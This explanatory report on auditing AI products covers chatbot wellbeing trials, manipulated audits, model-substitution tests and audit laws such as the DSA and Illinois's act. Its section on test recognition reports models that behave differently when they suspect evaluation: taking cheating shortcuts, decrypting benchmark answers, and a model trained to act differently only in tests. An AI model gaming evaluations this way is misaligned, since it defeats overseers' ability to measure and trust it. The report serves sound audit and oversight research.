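Researchers have mostly compared one version of a chatbot with another, as Cheng and colleagues did in their short experiments on flattery. A longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked at loneliness and dependence over four weeks.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on that trial, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

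On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes could come from the holidays or the season, as the researchers acknowledge. The trial can therefore compare kinds of chatbot use, but it can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

The trial's most alarming finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial didn't randomise how long people chatted, so this doesn't establish that use caused these outcomes, even though one of the paper's headings says that daily use "impacts" loneliness. Use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day, and people whose lives were getting worse during the month may have chatted more. The analysis adjusted for their initial loneliness, but that doesn't account for what happened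 to them afterwards.

The cleaner way to compare voice with text is to include everyone assigned to each, however long they chatted. At the same level of daily use, people with voice chatbots were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But voice itself increased use, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice, so six minutes a day was typical for someone speaking but a sign of unusual keenness in someone typing. Comparing people with the same daily use therefore brings back the kind of selection that randomisation was meant to remove.

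An auditor could improve on this design by adding a group that doesn't use a chatbot and randomising the amount of use, for example by paying some participants to stay under ten minutes a day. The auditor should also recruit people who already use chatbots heavily. Most of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion chatbot, and they showed very little dependence after the first week. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the study was not an outside audit.

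Trials matter even for outcomes that users think they can judge. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 real tasks, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's coding agents. The gap between perceived and measured speed is a more lasting reason for auditors to be wary of relying on users to report whether a product helped them.

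In METR's 2026 follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some kept tasks out of the study because they might have had to do them unaided. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the trial would have underestimated its benefits. Auditors may face the same difficulty with other products as more people come to depend on them, which is a reason to start trials early.

### Dropout and substitution

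Even a large randomised trial can give a biased answer if different kinds of people drop out of each group. If a chatbot makes some people very unwell and they stop answering surveys, those who remain will look healthier than the whole group is. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, people who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers checked how much this could matter by calculating bounds on the effect. This method removes the highest scorers from the group that kept more people until both groups have lost the same share, recalculates the effect, then repeats the process removing the lowest scorers instead. If the conclusion holds in both cases, dropout is unlikely to explain it. In a mental health trial, the auditor should also try to reach those who left and ask why.

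People who give up one product often turn to another. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use and found that people who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, while people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The trial therefore measured the effect of Instagram compared with other apps, rather than with time offline. Similarly, someone who stops using ChatGPT might switch to Claude or Gemini. A trial could still help show whether ChatGPT is worse than its rivals, but it wouldn't show what chatbots in general do to people. An auditor who wants to know that has to ask participants to give up all chatbots, and track whether they do.

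### Slow effects and effects on other people

Most trials last a few weeks, while people may use a product for years. If a chatbot lowered someone's wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations a month and the effect added up, the loss after five years would be 0.6 standard deviations, which is large. A one-month trial would need 160,000 people per group to detect the first month's effect. But effects can also fade. The posts that Piccardi and colleagues added made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterward. Auditors therefore shouldn't multiply a short-term effect by the number of months, or assume that a small one will stay small.

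Piccardi and colleagues compare their 2.1 degrees with about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. At that rate, national hostility would grow by less than 0.2 degrees during a three-month trial, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Meta's null results are therefore compatible with social media having contributed a lot to polarisation over a decade, though they are not evidence that it did.

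Companies are in the best position to study slow effects because they can keep a small random group of users off a new feature for years, as Twitter did with its personalised timeline. An auditor could ask for the results of such comparisons, or ask the company to start one when it launches a feature. The company's logs would show changes in use, but the auditor would need surveys to learn about changes in health or belief.

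Trials that randomise individuals also miss effects on everyone else. A person who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards. Milli and colleagues note that if the algorithm encourages angrier posts, both feeds they compared will contain more of them, and the comparison will understate the algorithm's influence. Friends and relatives can affect each other too. If a chatbot persuades one person of a conspiracy theory and that person convinces a sibling in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks.

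One solution is to randomise whole schools, workplaces or towns. Such a trial needs more people than one that randomises individuals, because people in the same place tend to resemble each other. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 between pupils in the same school, it needs about three times as many. To measure effects within couples or families, an auditor could recruit pairs, give the chatbot to one person in each pair and survey both. This would show, for example, whether a partner noticed the reluctance to apologise that Cheng and colleagues found among users of the flattering chatbot.

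### When a small average hides serious harm

An average effect near zero can mean that a product affected no one, or that it helped many people slightly and badly hurt a few. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in 100 worse off by one standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and an auditor who looked only at averages would again need 160,000 people per group to detect it.

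Counting the people who reach a serious level of harm, such as a score that would lead a clinician to diagnose depression, can be much easier. If the chatbot raised that share from 1% to 2%, a trial would need only about 2,300 people per group. The auditor has to choose the cut-off before seeing the data, because with enough possible cut-offs, one will probably show a difference by chance.

The same caution applies to subgroups. Allcott and colleagues found that deactivating Instagram seemed to help women aged 18 to 24 the most, while deactivating Facebook seemed to help people over 35. They hadn't planned these comparisons. An auditor who checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance threshold can expect about one false positive even if the system affects none of them, so such findings are best treated as predictions to test in the next trial.

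Trials are also least likely to include the people at greatest risk. An auditor can't ethically assign people with psychosis to use a chatbot known to reinforce delusions. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly for ethical reasons. An auditor could likewise give a safer version to some vulnerable users who already use a chatbot and compare them with those who keep the standard one. Clinicians would monitor both groups and could stop the trial.

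For the rarest harms, even this isn't practical. If a product doubled the rate of an event from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group. A large AI company could reach that number when it releases an update to a random share of its users first. An auditor could ask the company to use the same classifier to count how many users in each group show signs of a crisis after the update. But the update might change how people talk to the chatbot as well as how they feel, so clinicians who don't know which group each user is in should check a sample of the classifier's labels.

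## When a company or model behaves differently under audit

An audit measures how a product behaves while an auditor is testing it. This says little about ordinary use if the company or the model behaves differently during the audit, which can happen in four ways:

- The company prepares for the audit, for example by fixing only the cases it expects the auditor to check.
- The company gives the auditor altered answers or data.
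- An API serves a different model from the one it names.
- The model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

None of these requires bad intent. Facebook's faulty dataset, for example, was apparently an accident.

An example of preparation comes from Japan. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators typed into its public ad library when looking for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads they turned up. This removed real scams, but the regulators' searches no longer showed how many scam ads other people were seeing.

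Auditors can detect this kind of preparation by keeping some test prompts secret. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of the prompts the company has seen and 15% of the secret ones. The company has probably fixed the known prompts and little else. The auditor should split the prompts at random before showing the company any of them, because otherwise the secret ones might be harder. A secret prompt also works only once, because the company has a copy as soon as the auditor sends it.

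### What a black-box auditor can guarantee

The theory of manipulated audits mostly concerns classifiers that answer yes or no. Suppose a lender uses one to decide 1,000 loan applications, 500 from men and 500 from women. An auditor queries the model on 100 randomly chosen applications from each group, and it approves 60 from each, so the approval-rate gap in the sample is zero. If the lender answers honestly and keeps the same model, the gap among all 1,000 applicants is probably no more than about 12 percentage points.

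In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask what an auditor can still guarantee if a lender changes its model after the audit. They assume the new model must give the same answers on the applications the auditor queried, since the auditor could query them again, but can decide other applications differently. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate whichever of these models the lender switches to.

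In the example, the audit did not query 400 of the 500 applications in each group. If the new model can decide those applications in any way, it could approve anywhere from 12% (60 of 500) to 92% (460 of 500) of either group. The gap in approval rates could therefore reach 80 percentage points in either direction, even though the audit found no gap.

A lender with a simple model has much less freedom. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above a certain income, but not what that income is. The auditor can find the cutoff among 1,000 applicants with about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range, and then knows every decision. Yan and Zhang designed methods for choosing informative queries for more complicated models, although the best one takes too long to compute in practice.

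Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that clever queries lose this advantage if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. The answer to one application then reveals nothing about the next, so no strategy beats random sampling. If the auditor queries a share *s* of each group, the range of possible gaps is:

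- 2 − 2*s*
- 2 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6, or 160 percentage points, in the example

They reached a similar result for models that can memorise their training data and still predict new cases well, as many modern models do. They also tested 500 configurations of four common model types on three datasets and found that more flexible models left more room for manipulation.

These are worst cases, because most of the models the lender could switch to would approve the wrong people and lose it money. The experiments also used small tables of data and didn't test chatbots, though chatbots are far more flexible than the models they did test. But the theory shows that a single round of queries can't certify how a flexible model will behave later. The auditor needs to repeat the test or have some way to check that the model hasn't changed.

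### Altered answers

Yan and Zhang assume that the company answers the auditor's queries honestly. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper drops this assumption and calculates how many answers a company would have to change to pass a fairness audit. The number is at least:

- (true gap − allowed gap) × number of queries in the smaller group

If an audit splits 400 queries equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of unfairness. Hiding the same gap takes fewer changes if one group is small, because each answer then has more effect on that group's rate.

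To catch such changes, the auditor can include check items whose true answers they already know, perhaps from asking through an ordinary account. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers and can't recognise the check items, the chance that *k* of them will catch it is about:

- 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

If a company changes two of 400 answers, 50 check items have only a 22% chance of catching a change. If it changes 40, they will almost certainly catch at least one. Check items are therefore good at catching large alterations, but a company that would narrowly fail needs to change only a few answers to pass.

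Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make small alterations riskier. The company first answers a large set of questions and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random part of the set, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which part was chosen. A dishonest company would have to narrow the gap across the whole set, and by more than the minimum, because the auditor's part might happen to show a larger gap than the whole set does.

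In calculations based on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The real advantage may be smaller, however, because the calculations compare the fewest changes that could pass an ordinary audit with a number that would be enough to pass the new one reliably. In the dataset where one group made up only 8% of the items, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check items.

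The method also suits classifiers better than chatbots, because a chatbot's replies vary by chance. One reply that differs from the known answer proves nothing, so the auditor has to compare many replies from each source. Access to the model's internals can also help, and Goyal and colleagues found it mattered more for detecting swapped answers than for measuring fairness.

### Which model is answering

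Comparing many replies is also how outsiders check whether an API serves the model it names. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that needs only text:

1. Send about 25 prompts to the API and collect an average of ten replies to each.
2. Collect the same number from a trusted copy of the model with the same settings.
3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions where the text matches.
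4. Check whether replies match less between the two sources than within each source.
5. Repeat the comparison with replies shuffled between the sources, to see how large a difference chance could produce.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77% to detect changes such as compressing the model to save money or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It detected every replacement of one model with another, except for some within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three quarters of the time. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, at less than $1 per test, and flagged 11. A flag means the endpoint's replies differ from the original model's, but compression, unusual settings or a bug could each be the cause.

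Partial substitution is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that this test did no better than chance when a compressed model wrote 20% of the replies. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, because models can rarely report their own size or level of compression accurately, and a hidden instruction can often make them give another company's name. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are much more informative, but many providers don't share them.

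A newer test, TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), detects some partial substitutions from text alone. The auditor sends 200 prompts, collects one reply to each, and uses their own copy of the model to measure how unlikely each reply is. The test adjusts for harmless settings that make all the replies more or less likely, then counts those that still look very unlikely. Across 26 endpoints with no substitution, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, the substitute was the model's previous release, and the test never detected it, even with 400 prompts.

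This test requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. For closed models like these, they can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for three unofficial resellers, and 11 of their 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used such services, so some published results may describe the wrong model. They also warn that an endpoint could switch models after passing a check.

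For the developer's own API, an auditor may only be able to compare its answers with earlier ones, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does. This can reveal that the model has changed since the last check, but it can't show that the company described the model correctly in the first place or that the consumer app uses the same one.

### Models that recognise tests

Even if the company is honest and the right model answers, the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the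 level of American ones within a few months.

A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about tests unprompted or act on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 acted on such suspicions in automated safety tests, using tools that read the model's internal activity. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts contained signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely says whether these choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results, or in which direction.

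Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests for agents with similar situations in real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose changed performance in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

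However, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found in a quick experiment that announcing a test made Claude Fable 5.2 much less likely to take a shortcut. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version hardly changed (57% versus 53%). The author calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one task. The two findings may also be compatible, because the added line announced a test and also hinted at its purpose.

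Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the web-research benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answers.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort its measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 40% of an auditor's conversations as tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 3%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be 0.5%. Running more test conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The rule of three has the same limitation, because 600 test conversations without a failure provide little evidence about real conversations that the model treats differently.

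The auditor can't solve this by discarding conversations in which the model mentions a test. The remaining conversations may be easier cases, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to write code in a particular style only during tests. The model sometimes used that style without mentioning a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent remarks that it might be under evaluation made the tests unreliable.

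More realistic tests reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested much more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. In tests that simulated real use, three measures of test awareness were all within 2.6 times their real-world levels. Beam's developer reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the model voiced suspicion about as often in tests as in ordinary traffic, except in tests of attempts to bypass safeguards. This doesn't rule out suspicion that the model didn't voice.

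Both comparisons required records of real use, but an outsider could use donated conversations instead. The auditor could also run each prompt with and without a line saying that it is a test. A large difference in the model's behavior would be a clear warning that the results may not carry over to real use. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they do, since the model might have detected the test both times.

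### Checks open to outsiders

No single check covers all four problems, but outsiders can combine several.

| Check | What to compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Results from ordinary accounts before, during and after the announced audit | A model may recognise a test that its company doesn't know about |
| Donated records | Replies that users received and new replies to the same messages | Updates, memory and system prompts also cause differences |
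| Held-back items | Results on prompts the company has seen and on secret ones | The company may have prepared for the whole subject |
| Signed logs | The company's data and records it can no longer alter | Events that the company never logged |
| Staff testimony | Employees' accounts and the company's documents | Employees may not know, or may fear for their jobs |

The auditor should run the unannounced test with the same prompts and product version as the announced one. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of 500 announced conversations and 6% of 500 unannounced ones held in the same week. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The gap wouldn't prove deception, because the company might have given the auditor a different version by mistake, but the company would have to explain it.

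An auditor could use the API to generate new replies to donated conversations, as in DelusionEval, but the same selection problem arises. The new replies may look better only because people donated conversations that had gone badly. Running the conversations through the app as well helps distinguish this effect from a real difference between the app and the API. If the app's new replies are as bad as the donated ones but the API's are not, the API is a poor stand-in for the product. If both sets of new replies are better, selection or an update to the product is the more likely explanation.

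Signed logs are the hardest of these checks to get because the company has to build them. The closest existing technology is the secure enclave, which can sign a statement of which model produced a reply. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model in an enclave, handling 64 requests at a time, it processed only about 3% less text per second than it did outside the enclave. A company could also sign every reply it sends to users. A user's signed copy would then prove that a conversation had taken place, even if it was missing from the logs the company gave an auditor.

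Employees may know things that aren't in the logs, such as whether anyone changed a setting because an audit was coming. The auditor can ask several people separately, then look for the change in the company's records. Evidence from those records matters most under terms like Apollo's at OpenAI, which restrict what the evaluator can publish from interviews alone.

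## Judging a finished audit and whether it changed anything

Readers usually see only an audit's final report, or a headline figure taken from it. They can work out how much it proves by asking eight questions, in this order:

1. What does the auditor claim? "This chatbot endorsed a delusion in our tests" needs much less evidence than "this chatbot is unsafe".
2. Which product and version did the auditor examine, and on what dates?
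3. What access did the auditor have?
4. How large was the sample, who chose it, and what did the auditor count?
5. What did the auditor compare the result with?
6. What did the company withhold from the auditor, and what did anyone remove from the report?
7. Who chose the auditor, and who paid?
8. What result would have counted as a failure, and did the auditor decide this before seeing the data?

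A long list of documents doesn't show that an auditor had good access. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

The answer about the sample should cover how the auditor appeared to the model. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company employees.

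A pass means little if almost every product would have passed. Suppose half of all chatbots have a certain fault, and an audit passes 95% of those without it. If the audit also passes 80% of the faulty ones, a pass raises the chance that a chatbot lacks the fault from 50% to only 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). If it passes just 10% of the faulty ones, the chance rises to 90%.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation come with a standard summary, or card, stating who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. They found that most existing reports left out important information, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and level of access. A card makes such gaps easier to see because missing information leaves an empty field. But it relies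 on auditors to fill it in honestly, and a complete card can still describe a poor audit.

### Paid audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for yearly audits. The first reports, published in late 2024, covered 19 services. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of these audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

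Two analyses show how the auditors worked. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared how auditors of a wider group of platforms checked recommender systems. Their findings answer the eight questions roughly as follows:

| Question | Answer in the first-round audits of recommender systems |
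|---|---|
| Claim | The platform complied, or didn't, with certain articles of the Act |
| Product and version | The service from August 2023 to June 2024, though its software kept changing |
| Access | Documents, interviews, screenshots and some code |
| Sample | Often unclear |
| Comparator | For YouTube, recommendations before and after a change of settings; for several others, none |
| Withheld | Confidential annexes, and some definitions |
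| Choice and payment | The platform chose and paid the auditor |
| Failure | No threshold in the Act; platforms and auditors supplied their own |

The last row matters most. For example, the Act requires users' options for changing their recommendations to be "directly and easily accessible", but doesn't define that phrase. Chapman found that Pinterest took it to mean a pop-up that users could reach with one click, while Snap took it to mean tools available to all users. TikTok's definition was redacted, so readers can't tell what its auditor was checking for. In the Facebook report, EY acknowledged that many obligations needed the platform's own definitions or benchmarks.

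A definition can also remove the hard part of an audit. The Act forbids platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In Meta's audits, EY defined a user's age as the age the user had stated. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 25 would count as an adult, and the auditor wouldn't need to test whether Meta could tell that the user was a minor.

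Solarova and colleagues found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical in methods and conclusions. Meta owns both services and may use the same controls on each, so the similarity doesn't prove carelessness. But the services have different users, and the reports contain little evidence that EY looked for differences.

TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it lacked sufficient evidence about all the changes to the recommender to determine whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the period. It therefore reached a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditor, EY, reached a positive conclusion after claiming to have validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguished minors from adults, but it gave no accuracy figure. Ranking the platforms by these conclusions would penalise TikTok because its auditor was more candid about what it didn't know. The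 confidential annexes may contain the missing figures, but the public can't check.

Part of the problem is that the firms used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting records and interviewing managers. Solarova and colleagues explain that these methods suit systems that stay the same unless somebody changes them. A recommender constantly retrains on new data, so an auditor who checks it one day learns little about how it will behave the next month. They also cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok offered explanations would not have discovered that these were false. They propose testing platforms with simulated users, as academic auditors already do.

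### What later rounds improved

The results of the second round, published in late 2025, look bad or good depending on what is counted. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. But KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG's percentages appear to be for opinions on individual obligations, and failing one obligation is enough to make a service's overall opinion negative. A service with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would have a 95% chance of failing at least one.

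The rise in positive opinions could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that platforms learned what auditors wanted to see. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

A clearer improvement is that readers can now follow some failures from one year to the next. When an opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor has to recommend ways to fix the problem, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The second-round report on Google Play (Google, 2025) separates failures the company had since fixed from those it hadn't.

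The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026 and is not yet complete. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. This partly addresses the problem of private definitions, because readers can judge different platforms against the same text. The guidelines cover only minors, though, and Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports still don't show whether companies are keeping users safe.

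Pornhub's audits are the best evidence that a paid auditor can be tough. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The finding was public, but Pornhub didn't change its policy. An auditor can't force a company to act, so the result now depends on the Commission.

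### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish audits of their automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

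For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found that 18 employers, fewer than 5%, had posted audits, and only 13 had posted the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, uses a tool the law doesn't cover, or uses no tool at all.

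In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city's enforcement agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should lead more employers to post audits, but it won't by itself bring more tools within the law's scope.

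### Whether audits change products

The best-known evidence that an audit can improve a product comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The next year, in *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini reported a new test of the three companies' software on the same photographs, along with software from two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos.

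| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved a lot and did better than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. Those two could also have read about the problem, so this suggests that naming a company puts more pressure on it than publicising a fault in its industry.

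The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so they might have improved just as much as the named companies, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, and could have improved on similar photographs more than on others. An auditor could get stronger evidence by testing several companies at the start, naming only some of them, and retesting them all later with secret items. Leaving a company unnamed is harder to justify if its product is dangerous, but the auditor could tell that company about the fault privately.

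For chatbots and agents, the clearest fixes have followed narrow findings about security. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT's agent that, combined with another attack, could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The center could show that the attack worked, and OpenAI could check that the fix stopped it. Few people at OpenAI would have wanted to keep the flaws, whereas acting on a finding about flattery might mean changing something that users like.

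The newest chatbots in Transluce's study reinforced delusions less often than older ones, but the reason is harder to identify. By the time they were released, OpenAI and its rivals had faced lawsuits, bad press and criticism from clinicians as well as outside tests. No comparison group faced the other pressures without the tests. Outside tests probably helped to define the problem and measure progress, but we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement they caused.

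The Grok images show that an audit doesn't necessarily cause the changes that follow it. X had restricted the feature about two weeks before the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its estimate of 3 million images, so the estimate can't have caused those restrictions. Earlier counts by other outsiders may have contributed, along with pressure from victims and governments. The estimate doesn't seem to have changed how X describes the risk, either. Scott and Jahangir report that X acknowledges in its 2026 risk assessment that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treats the danger as coming from images made elsewhere.

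### Laws that require outside audits of general-purpose AI

Few laws require outside audits of general-purpose AI systems. As of early December 2026, the main ones were the DSA and a new law in Illinois. California and Virginia have passed laws about auditors, but those laws don't require an audit.

| Law | Is an outside audit compulsory? | When it starts | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
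| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, every year, for ChatGPT as a search engine | Duties apply by January 2027 | Compliance with the Act, including how OpenAI assesses and reduces risks |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year, for the largest developers | January 2028 | Compliance with the law and the company's internal controls |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Auditor registry by January 2029 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law |
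| Virginia HB 797 | No | A licensing bill could follow in 2027 | Not yet decided |

As with data access, it is unsettled whether the DSA's audit duty covers ordinary chat as well as search. The first platforms' audit reports appeared about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, the first public audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028.

Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The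 auditor checks whether the developer follows its plan and meets its other duties under the law, so a thorough audit could contain nothing about delusions, flattery or discrimination.

The engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out the terms, although legislators could still have amended it after that stage. It answers several of the eight questions by law:

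- The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. The company can pay the auditor, but not an amount that depends on the result.
- The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
- The report must describe the methods, the information reviewed, any material deviations from the law and any conflicts of interest.
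- The company publishes the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but has to describe and justify what it removes, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

These disclosure rules are better than those many voluntary audits follow. The provisions on failure are weaker, because the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the auditor decides whether it has "substantially complied". The penalties are also small. Levi and colleagues give a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of yearly revenue, while fines under the DSA can reach 6%.

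California has started by regulating the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one law sets criteria for independent verification organisations and the other creates a public registry. From 2029, only those on the registry will be allowed to carry out a "covered" audit, meaning an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, an academic who tests a chatbot for flattery shouldn't have to register. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, arguing that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

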